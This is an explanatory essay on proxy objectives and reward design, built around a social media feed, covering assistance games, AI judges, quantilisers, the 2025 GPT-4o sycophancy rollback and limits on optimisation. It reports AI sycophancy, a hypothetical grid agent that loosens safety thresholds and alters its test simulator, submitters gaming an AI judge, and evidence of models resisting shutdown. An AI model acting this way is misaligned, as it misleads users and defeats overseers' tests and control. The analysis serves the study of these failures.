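$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto e^{\beta V(\tilde r,r^*)}\qquad\qquad P(r^*\mid\tilde r)\propto P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\,P(r^*)$$

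The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing objectives, and $P(r^*)$ is how likely each goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose the feed's designer wrote "one point per minute watched" when there was no fabricated footage. Under one possible goal, every minute is worth 1, while under another, a minute of genuine footage is worth 1 and a minute of fabricated footage is worth −2. Both goals would have led the designer to write the same formula, so the formula doesn't favour either goal over the other. The system has to rely on the probabilities it assigned to the two goals beforehand.

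| | Genuine clip (3 minutes) | Fabricated clip (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Written objective | 3 | **5** |
| Average, if the second goal is 30% likely | **3** | 0.5 |
| Average, if the second goal is 10% likely | 3 | **3.5** |
| Worst case | **3** | −10 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their system avoid actions that could turn out badly under some plausible goal. In their simulations, this caution helped prevent harmful side effects when an agent met something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. In a video feed, however, the same caution would keep out the first sign-language videos as well as the first fabricated ones. The system also has to detect that something is new, and a feed that records only the length and topic of each clip could not distinguish these videos from familiar ones.

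The method assumes that the written objective worked well in the original situations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states this assumption and has the designer compare candidate objectives, which gives the system more to learn from. It is a poor assumption for a feed that already showed people too much they regretted watching, because the system would infer that the designer intended this.

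*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate objective for each situation, and the system looks for a goal that would explain all of them. A feed's staff could write one formula for sport, another for health and another for breaking news without having to find weights that suit all three. Stray and colleagues suggested in 2021 that recommender systems could combine their metrics this way, though they reported no trial.

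### Letting the system ask

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the reward as $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. The machine starts with probabilities for $\theta$, updates them as it watches the person, and acts on them. Teaching and learning both raise the shared reward, so the designer does not have to reward either separately.

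The machine can therefore calculate whether a question is worth asking. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the viewer is happy to see fabricated clips, so that this one is worth 5 to them, and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Without asking, the feed should show the genuine clip, which is worth 3. If it asks first, it can show whichever clip suits the viewer, for an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. Asking is worthwhile if the bother to the viewer is less than the gain of 1.4. If one answer settles ten similar choices, the gain rises to 14.

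A feed run this way would ask most often when a new kind of content appeared, and less often once it had learned the answer. A machine that becomes less certain what a person wants typically does not act, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). For a feed, that would mean leaving the fabricated clip out for now. Existing feeds are difficult to teach because endless scrolling and autoplay give people few ways to show what they want. Stray and colleagues note that many problems with recommender systems ease when users express their intent more clearly, as they do in a search engine.

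The evidence comes mostly from small artificial tasks. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier games with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Its own assistant helps people build structures in a version of Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. People needed fewer actions to finish with its help. But people often open a feed without knowing what they want from it, unlike someone building a house, who knows roughly what it should look like.

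*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that a person and an assistant who learn together over many rounds can achieve about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy, minus a shortfall. The average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds rises about sixteenfold, or about fourfold if the two agree on a simple code beforehand. These guarantees assume that the person and the assistant share an objective, which is the hardest condition to meet on a commercial platform.

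The basic game also involves only one person, but a fabricated video affects the politician it depicts and the voters who believe it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a machine that serves several people who want different things by maximising the sum of their payoffs. A person who knows this can gain by exaggerating their preferences. In their version, people show their preferences through choices whose results they have to live with, so lying leaves them worse off. A feed could similarly limit each user to a few "show me less" requests a week.

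### Judging items against a principle in words

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can judge items without first being trained on comparisons of similar ones. The designer writes a principle, such as "do not promote a video that would make a reasonable viewer believe something false about a real person". The model receives this principle with a description of each video and returns a score, which the feed can use directly for ranking. Alternatively, the model can compare many pairs of items, and engineers can use the results to train a reward model that takes less compute to run.

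The principle helps most with new content such as fabricated videos, which it covers from the day they appear. People who cannot program can read it, object to it and propose different wording, as the thousand Americans who wrote principles for a chatbot did. The model can also apply it to far more posts than human raters could.

The proxy is now the model's reading of the words. Wang and colleagues argue that a system trained on an AI judge's verdicts is optimising for one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. People submitting content can also search for wording that gets past the judge. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of fabricated videos, and each version has an independent chance of passing, someone who submits 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

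A written principle may be too vague to settle a case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot told to "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and each is helpful in some sense. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may lead it to refuse all medical questions. Designers can reduce the problem by attaching worked examples to each principle, as courts rely on earlier cases. They would still need to compare the AI judge's verdicts with those of people who have discussed what the principle means, and to check its highest-scoring items most carefully.

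### When choices are poor evidence

All these methods depend on what people choose or say, and someone's choice in the moment may differ from their judgment later. A reward model fitted to clicks will learn to predict clicks, whether or not people are later glad they clicked. Similarly, if the machine in an assistance game models people as always acting on what they want, it will treat an hour of scrolling as evidence that the person wants more, even if they regret it.

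Designers can respond by asking people for considered judgments. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their past month's recommendations, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matched their goals. A platform would get at most twelve such answers a year from each user, far too few to rank individual posts, but it could use them to learn which everyday signals predict a month that users rate well. Economists have also proposed ignoring choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody has to decide which conditions to exclude, and that this can't be determined from the choices. That is right, but counting every click is also a judgment, and a company can defend ignoring what people click while drunk or grieving.

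Pooling people's comparisons can also go against the majority. If the 100 users in the earlier vote compared every pair of feeds and a company fitted a reward model to their answers, the friends-first feed would get the highest score, as it did under the points rule, although 60 of them preferred engagement ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, in general, fitting one score to the choices of people who want different things amounts to using the points rule, even if the people fitting it don't realise they have chosen a voting rule.

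One proposal is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each item. If half of viewers would give a satirical fabricated video 9 out of 10 and the other half would give it 1, an ordinary reward model could treat it like a dull clip that everyone gives 5. A wide range shows that people disagree. In a chatbot experiment where some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, using the range cautiously made it harder to trick the chatbot into harmful answers. The range does not show whose view should prevail, so the company running the feed still has to personalise it or openly choose a rule for handling the disagreement.

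The third difficulty is that a system can change the preferences it learns from. Suppose a viewer rates genuine clips 6 and fabricated ones 4. After a month of mostly fabricated clips, they rate fabricated clips 7 and genuine ones 3. A system that maximises next month's ratings does best by causing this change, since it ends with a rating of 7 instead of 6. By the viewer's original standards, though, the feed has got worse.

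*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, simulates a related effect, in which repeated short-term comfort slowly builds up harm. Agents trained on engagement learned to offer immediate relief but did not reduce the underlying loneliness. The researchers built the harm into the simulation, so the results show what such training would do under those conditions, not how common those conditions are.

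A designer could judge the feed by the preferences people had at the start, or penalise any change in them. But that would also penalise a feed that introduced somebody to opera. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of judging a system whose users' preferences change. Each either allowed influence that seemed wrong or made the system too cautious to be useful. A more modest safeguard is to keep some users on a feed that does not adapt to them, and to investigate when the other users' tastes start to move in a direction that suits the platform.

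### How an update to ChatGPT learned to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the chatbot told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

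OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

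For example, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the honest reply has the higher total score as long as the weight on thumbs-up is below 0.75. Above that, training favours the flattering reply, even though the honest reply still scores 0.3 higher on the main signal.

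| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none used for launch decisions measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Users liked the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said that the model felt slightly off |

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and ChatGPT usage, which share the weakness of the signal OpenAI had just added to training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people were also more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH went too far in validating users and keeping them talking. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong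 decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of a problem that began earlier and continued through the summer.

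OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It promised to test for sycophancy before launch, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also said that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

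For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early use, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI does not say who or what did the scoring. If training and testing used the same scorer, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well with it rather than becoming less sycophantic. Outside tests are therefore useful. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

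Many users still wanted the old model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after a backlash and retired it only in February 2026. One man said it had talked him out of suicide. His preference for GPT-4o was presumably considered, and OpenAI's staff had considered reasons for thinking the model unsafe for others. Better measurement of what users want would not have resolved that conflict. The pressure to raise usage also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

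### Norms that suit a system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target, however well a system learns them. They argue that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. People already judge professionals this way. A good accountant does what clients want within limits that no client can waive, and does not need to work out their deepest desires first.

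To specify a feed like this, a designer would first decide what role it plays. If it acts as a news editor, its norms might include checking where striking footage came from before promoting it, and giving a correction as much prominence as the original mistake. The feed would then hold the fabricated video until it had been checked, or label it, even if a viewer might enjoy it. If an assistant acts as a tutor, its norms would rule out writing the exam answer, because tutors explain ideas but do not sit their pupils' exams. The same assistant could properly write a whole report for an office worker who needed one.

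Norms mostly rule actions out, so they work more like constraints than goals to maximise. A feed would still need another measure to rank the acceptable posts. People also disagree about which role a feed has. A company may say it only provides a noticeboard, while its critics hold it to the standards of a newspaper.

A system also has to learn how norms vary between communities. Edelman and colleagues describe automated moderators that ban members of a minority group for using a slur the group has reclaimed. They suggest that software could learn local norms by looking for shared behaviour that individual desires don't explain, or by working out which rules everyone affected could accept. Research on both approaches is at an early stage. The best evidence for role norms is that human professions have long relied on them, though professions also have training, licences and disciplinary hearings,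 which a feed lacks.

### Recording why something matters

Edelman and colleagues favour "thick models of value". A list of preferences records that someone puts A above B but not why. A thick model also records the reasons and how the person's values fit together. It limits what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, but does not choose anyone's values for them. An impulse, a slogan or a means to a further end would not qualify.

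The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". To collect them, a language model first interviews people about what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response to a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to mention whether the girl could consult mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would be growing wiser. The software links the values by these judgments and picks out those that people most often considered wiser.

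To decide what a feed should optimise, a company could interview users who say they want connection with their friends. One might explain that a good post tells them something they would ask the friend about when they next meet. A language model could then score posts by that standard, and a post that only prompted a quick like would score poorly. Similarly, an assistant might learn that a user who wants to live healthily cares about enjoying exercise, and it would then stop recommending ways to improve their blood test results.

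In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but a process can seem fair and still produce a poor assistant. The method ends with a set of values, and the 89% figure does not measure how well a chatbot or a feed can be trained to follow them. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

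The interview may also change people's answers. Someone who cites the Bible may be giving their actual reason, and a language model that keeps asking for deeper reasons could lead them towards an answer that sounds more reasonable to its makers. Researchers could check for this by having different models and some human interviewers question the same people, then comparing the results. The second step also pools people's comparisons, this time of values instead of posts, so it again needs a rule for combining the views of people who disagree.

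Defenders of preferences can reply that a detailed enough preference model could represent all of this, including a wish to follow norms or to become wiser. Edelman and colleagues largely agree that this is mathematically possible, but answer that such models have no natural place for reasons, so designers leave reasons out. If a company building a feed has recorded why people wanted to see their friends' posts, it can consult those reasons when fabricated videos arrive, whereas a record of clicks would only show what people did before.

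## Limiting how hard the system optimises

A designer who has improved an objective as far as possible may still not trust it at its highest scores. One response is to keep the objective but optimise it less hard, accepting a lower proxy score to avoid the options where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. Each way of doing this requires information that the objective leaves out, such as what ordinary behaviour looks like or whether things are getting worse.

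### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. For example, a company might need people to spend an average of 20 minutes a day on its feed to cover its costs, and accept any ranking formula that achieves this. The company gives up whatever a higher average would have earned, and it assumes that most formulas above the threshold are harmless.

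The rule does not determine which acceptable option to choose. The formula that maximises time also passes the 20-minute test, so the company could launch it without breaking the rule. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises a similar objection about AI agents. A satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

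Choosing at random among the acceptable options makes the system less likely to pick the worst ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that first visits every state it can reach, then stays in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is high enough. Some observed rewards are false, but if few are, the agent's average loss over time is close to zero. In the feed, if 500 formulas reach 20 minutes and five do so by exploiting a fault, a random choice picks one of those five 1% of the time. If the company raises the threshold until only those five pass, choosing at random gives no protection.

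### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, developed this idea into the quantiliser in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action under ordinary behaviour. For a feed, this could be how often a human editor would put each post at the top. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With $q=1$ it imitates the editor, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among posts the editor might put at the top.

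The attraction is a limit on harm that nobody has measured. Write $D(a)$ for the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and $h(a)$ for the unmeasured harm it does, which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most $1/q$, so:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

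If $q$ is 0.01 and ordinary behaviour does 0.001 units of harm on average, the quantiliser does at most 0.1 on average. Suppose the editor is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 posts, ten of which do one unit of harm each. The best 1% is 100 posts. At worst, these include all ten harmful posts, and the quantiliser picks a harmful post 10% of the time. A maximiser might pick one every time. The designer doesn't need to know which posts are harmful, or why. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilisers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

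The earlier example of rare faults shows how $q$ affects the goal. There are again 10,000 options, and the goal and the ordinary errors vary equally. This time exactly ten options have faults that add at least 20 points to their scores, regardless of how good the options are.

| Fraction kept ($q$) | Chance of picking a faulty score | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 |
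| 0.01 | 10% | **1.7** |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

Without faults, the quantiliser with $q=0.01$ would achieve 1.9 and a maximiser 2.7, so caution lowers the result by about 0.8. With the faults, the maximiser achieves nothing. But the designer has to choose $q$ without seeing the last column. *Embedded Agency* describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The proxy score rises with each row down the table, so a company that set $q$ by watching the proxy would go past the best value.

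A quantiliser also does not restrain the people or systems around it. If staff test 200 quantilised versions of a feed and launch whichever gets the most engagement, they restore much of the optimisation pressure that the quantiliser removed. *Embedded Agency* raises a related concern that a quantilising AI agent has no special reason to keep its limit when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI is more hopeful, because an agent is unlikely to hand over to a maximiser if its base distribution gives that action a low probability.

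### When ordinary behaviour is not a safe starting point

The bound is useful only if the base behaviour does little harm. If the worst possible harm is 1 and the base behaviour already does 0.02 on average, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ has a bound of $0.02/0.01=2$, which rules out nothing. A feed's own history is therefore a doubtful base, because engagement ranking has already shaped it. A spammer could manipulate a base drawn from everything people post by posting 10,000 advertisements, which would make advertisements count as ordinary behaviour. An editor's choices would be safer, but they cover few posts and reflect the editor's tastes.

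Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the necessary condition more exactly. He divides the designer's goal into the reward they wrote down and the part they left out. The people whose behaviour forms the base must, on average, do acceptably on the part left out. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget to warn against some mistakes, but ought not to forget the ones they often make themselves. This condition fails if an editor regularly promotes misleading headlines and writes a formula with no penalty for them.

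Carey then finds that the strategy with the best guaranteed performance depends on how wrong the written reward can be. If the reward can overstate an option's value without limit but understate it only by a limited amount, quantilising gives the best guarantee. If only the overstatement is limited, either maximising the reward or imitating people gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee. A designer therefore has a stronger case for using a quantiliser when worried about hidden disasters than when worried about hidden benefits.

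His experiments gave mixed results. In three computer games, he gave software a misleading reward and recordings of people playing. One game rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and a maximiser learned to make it lean until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. These comparisons don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

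Ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games, as Taylor showed, and a feed makes thousands of choices for each user. Suppose that one video about extreme dieting does no harm but three in a row do, and that an editor would pick such a video once in 1,000 times. Three in a row would ordinarily happen once in a billion times. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ could pick such a video up to a tenth of the time, and three in a row up to once in 1,000 times, a million times the ordinary rate. Applying the limit to whole sessions instead of single posts would cap the increase at a factor of 100, but the designer would then need to know what an ordinary session looks like.

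### Stopping when things get worse

Another option, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to build the best available proxy, let the system optimise it normally, and stop as soon as performance on the goal starts to fall. The designer then looks for a better proxy and begins again. This requires much less knowledge than measuring the goal, since the designer only has to tell whether performance on it is improving or getting worse.

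In the earlier model of a feed with four features, a company that stopped at the peak would raise the goal from 18 to 20. If its evidence about community well-being arrived late, it might not stop until the goal had fallen to 16, leaving everyone worse off than if it had never started. Neth adds that the goal can fall from the first step, so even stopping promptly does not guarantee an improvement.

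Neth thinks the strategy is plausible for public policy and for AI, but that people will often struggle to tell whether they are getting closer to the goal or further from it, because the effects can come late. An organisation may also keep optimising after the proxy has failed, for legal or institutional reasons. AI systems might resist being switched off. Neth notes some evidence of this in current language models, though it's unclear how much of it is role play, and he considers this problem easier than finding the right proxy for every situation. Ranking software doesn't resist being switched off, but a company whose income depends on the proxy may resist switching it off.

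Stopping also does not undo the changes the system has already made. The X users, for example, kept following accounts they had found through the algorithmic feed. A company that wants to reverse such changes has to plan for that separately.

### Using several proxies, or replacing them

Using several proxies at once can catch errors that a single proxy would miss. The system might rank each post by the lowest of its scores for predicted likes, predicted survey answers and quality, so that no post can rank highly on one score alone. If a fault inflates each score one time in 1,000 and the faults are independent, all three scores are inflated together only one time in a billion. The faults are unlikely to be independent if the same fake accounts can inflate two of the scores. The method also gives a low rank to posts that are good in a way that one of the proxies cannot detect, such as a useful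 warning that nobody enjoys reading.

Neth accepts that using several proxies can help, and notes that machine learning researchers already do this, but he points out that the set can still omit something important that nobody can measure. For example, measuring people's enjoyment of a feed in three ways does not protect the residents of a country whose politicians tailor their posts to that feed.

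Replacing the proxy as it becomes less useful could in principle do better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who checks a system at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or turn it off. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to turn it off at once, since the system could greatly reduce a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. They therefore assume that the system reduces an omitted feature only when this frees resources for the features in the proxy.

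The person then chooses the proxy by sensitivity, which is roughly how much the goal would gain if the system spent a little more of its limited resources on a feature. For the four-feature feed, where the squares of the features can sum to at most 100, the sensitivity of feature $i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. The table compares two of the feed's earlier states.

| State of the feed | Sensitivity of revenue and quality | Sensitivity of variety and well-being | Features to put in the proxy |
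|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and quality 3, variety and well-being 6 | **0.17** | 0.08 | Revenue and quality |
| Revenue and quality 6, variety and well-being 3.7 | 0.08 | **0.14** | Variety and well-being |

If the proxy always contains the most sensitive features, and the system changes things slowly enough between checks, the goal rises at every step until the features that matter most are equally sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the feed can reach the best possible state, provided that the proxy contains the most and least sensitive features at each check and the system holds everything else constant.

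Neth objects that this requires measuring what the designer could not measure. In the example, the company left variety and well-being out of the original proxy because they were hard to measure, but under the second row of the table it would have to optimise those two. It would also have to know how each feature affects the goal to calculate the sensitivities, and track the other features to hold them constant, and a company that could do all this would have little need for a proxy.

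He still thinks the broad lesson is right, and that changing proxies can sometimes prevent failure. The move from clicks to watch time solved a problem even though nobody had calculated a sensitivity. A company that hasn't measured sensitivities can change the proxy slowly and keep collecting rough evidence about whatever the proxy leaves out, but there is no guarantee that each change will help.

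### Why a more capable system may need a tighter limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that limits become more important as systems become more capable. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. Such objectives let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they are dangerous because a capable system may score highly in a way the designer never thought to exclude.

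Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. In the first, an untrained robot acts at random and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, an extremely capable robot maximises an arbitrary formula and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's goal that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the minimum number of bits is:

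$$I\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{p}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-p}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of outcomes that are safe, $V$ is the designer's required probability of a safe outcome, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the probability that any given outcome is attainable. The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones. Dividing by $p_{\text{att}}$ accounts for this.

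If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe one, the term in brackets is about 4 bits. If one outcome in a billion is attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person who chooses the better of two outputs provides at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an AI agent that maintains a company's software. They say that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

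One example is an agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could forbid these two tricks after discovering them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

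The theorem depends on several assumptions, and a social media feed meets few of them fully.

| Assumption | Does a social media feed meet it? |
|---|---|
| The designer fixes the objective before the system learns about the world | Mostly not: X changed its weights repeatedly in 2026, though engagement stayed central |
| The objective scores only outcomes | Partly: predicted reactions are outcomes, but platforms also ban some posts whatever reaction they would get |
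| The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others | No: if one threatening message is harmful, similar ones probably are too |
| The system knows its environment and finds the best available strategy | No: ranking software mostly chooses among posts that people have written |
| Competently pursuing an arbitrary formula is far worse than acting at random | Doubtful: people would probably leave a feed ranked by an arbitrary formula |

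The theorem therefore does not show that engagement ranking leads to catastrophe. A platform comes closer to meeting the fourth assumption when its staff and authors all look for ways to raise the same number, helped by A/B tests, but even together they are far from all-knowing.

Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that today's AI developers produce. Their proof doesn't support a claim that strong, because those objectives rely on similar outcomes having similar values. They do prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups, with the same value throughout each group and no connection between groups. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, but leave more realistic kinds of similarity to later work. They also acknowledge that developers usually stop training a system before releasing it, and that a system that no longer learns may not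 be pursuing an objective in the theorem's sense.

They call their second main result "Goldilocks' Law". It concerns a system that weighs its proxy score against how far it departs from a safe default:

$$\lambda\times(\text{expected proxy score})-(\text{distance from the default})$$

The number $\lambda$ represents optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ give a better result than the default. The main condition is that some of the default strategies are sometimes better than others. The theorem doesn't give the right value of $\lambda$ or the size of the improvement, so it isn't enough to build such a system.

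Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty during training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. A penalty is weaker than a quantiliser's limit because a large enough proxy score can outweigh it. Carey shows that methods which choose a single action by adding an imitation reward to a performance reward can do unlimited damage if the written reward is wrong.

### Deciding without an optimiser

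The most restrained option is not to optimise at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues for this in decisions about individuals. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict someone's future and basing a decision on the prediction, as courts do when they use COMPAS's forecasts of reoffending. The paper argues that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. It concludes that every such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

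Wang and colleagues tested their case by reviewing 387 documents, including reports and articles. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write that the problems cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms". This framing is useful because a critic can check whether a tool delivers what its sellers promise without first settling what justice requires. The argument applies less directly to a feed, where a bad prediction usually bores someone for a minute rather than depriving them of their freedom. But it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to optimise, and a designer can accept that for any system.

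The obvious reply is that refusing to optimise is not neutral, because every rule favours somebody.

| Rule | Whom it tends to favour | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | People who post often | Good posts from people who post rarely |
| A fixed rule, such as extra care for anyone with three chronic illnesses | People whose needs fit the written criteria | Help for unusual cases |
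| Human discretion | People the decision-maker knows or remembers | Speed and consistency |
| A lottery among everyone eligible | People who know how to apply | Any attention to differences in need |

If someone follows 20 friends who each post once a day and one news site that posts 40 times a day, the news site will fill two-thirds of their chronological feed. The food charity's dispatchers had favoured convenient recipients, and Facebook's chronological feeds showed more content from untrustworthy sources. Anyone who proposes one of these rules should have to defend its results, just as they would have to defend a formula.

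Simple rules have biases, but they don't fail in the same way as an optimiser. Chronological order favours a news site that posts often, but it does so by the same amount every day and does not search for new ways to favour it. The reader can see the cause and unfollow the site. People can still exploit the rule by posting more often, but the software doesn't help them find the rule's weaknesses. A simple rule's errors are therefore easier to predict, though they may be larger than those of a good optimiser.

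Whether to use prediction or a rule or lottery depends on how much the prediction adds and how much harm a mistake does. If Netflix abandoned prediction, people would lose recommendations they use, while a bad recommendation does them little harm. The case for a rule or a lottery is stronger when predictions are poor, the decision can ruin someone's life, and that person cannot easily contest it.

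A lottery also produces evidence. If a health programme has 500 places and 2,000 patients who clearly qualify, choosing among them at random treats them equally and creates two groups that differ only by chance. Comparing the groups a year later would show whether the extra care helped, which would be harder to tell if the system had always chosen the patients with the highest scores.

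## Testing a new objective and noticing when it fails

A platform that wants to replace engagement as its ranking objective can compare the new objective with the old one in a randomised A/B test. But almost any new objective will look successful by some measure over some period, so the platform has to decide beforehand what would count as success.

### What to settle before the trial begins

Suppose a platform plans to rank posts by predicted answers to "Was this post worth your time?" The new feed will probably get better answers, because the system selects posts that it predicts will get them. This would show that the optimisation works, but not that users are better off. The platform should therefore judge the feed by outcomes outside the formula, such as what users know about the week's news or whether they later regret the time they spent. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering model did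 not measure any such outcome.

The platform should also write down its list of outcomes in advance. If a feed has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Researchers guard against this by preregistration, which means publishing their methods and the outcomes they will measure before they see any results, so they can't pick out an outcome that passed by chance.

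The control group keeps the old feed and should differ from the other groups only in how its feed is ranked. If the new software takes a second longer to load, some users may leave because of the delay, and the platform would wrongly blame the new objective.

The platform also needs a rule for when to stop a test. Staff who check the results repeatedly and stop at the first significant one will see too many false successes. Five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false result from 5% to about 14%. The platform can avoid this by fixing the end date or using a statistical method that allows for repeated checks.

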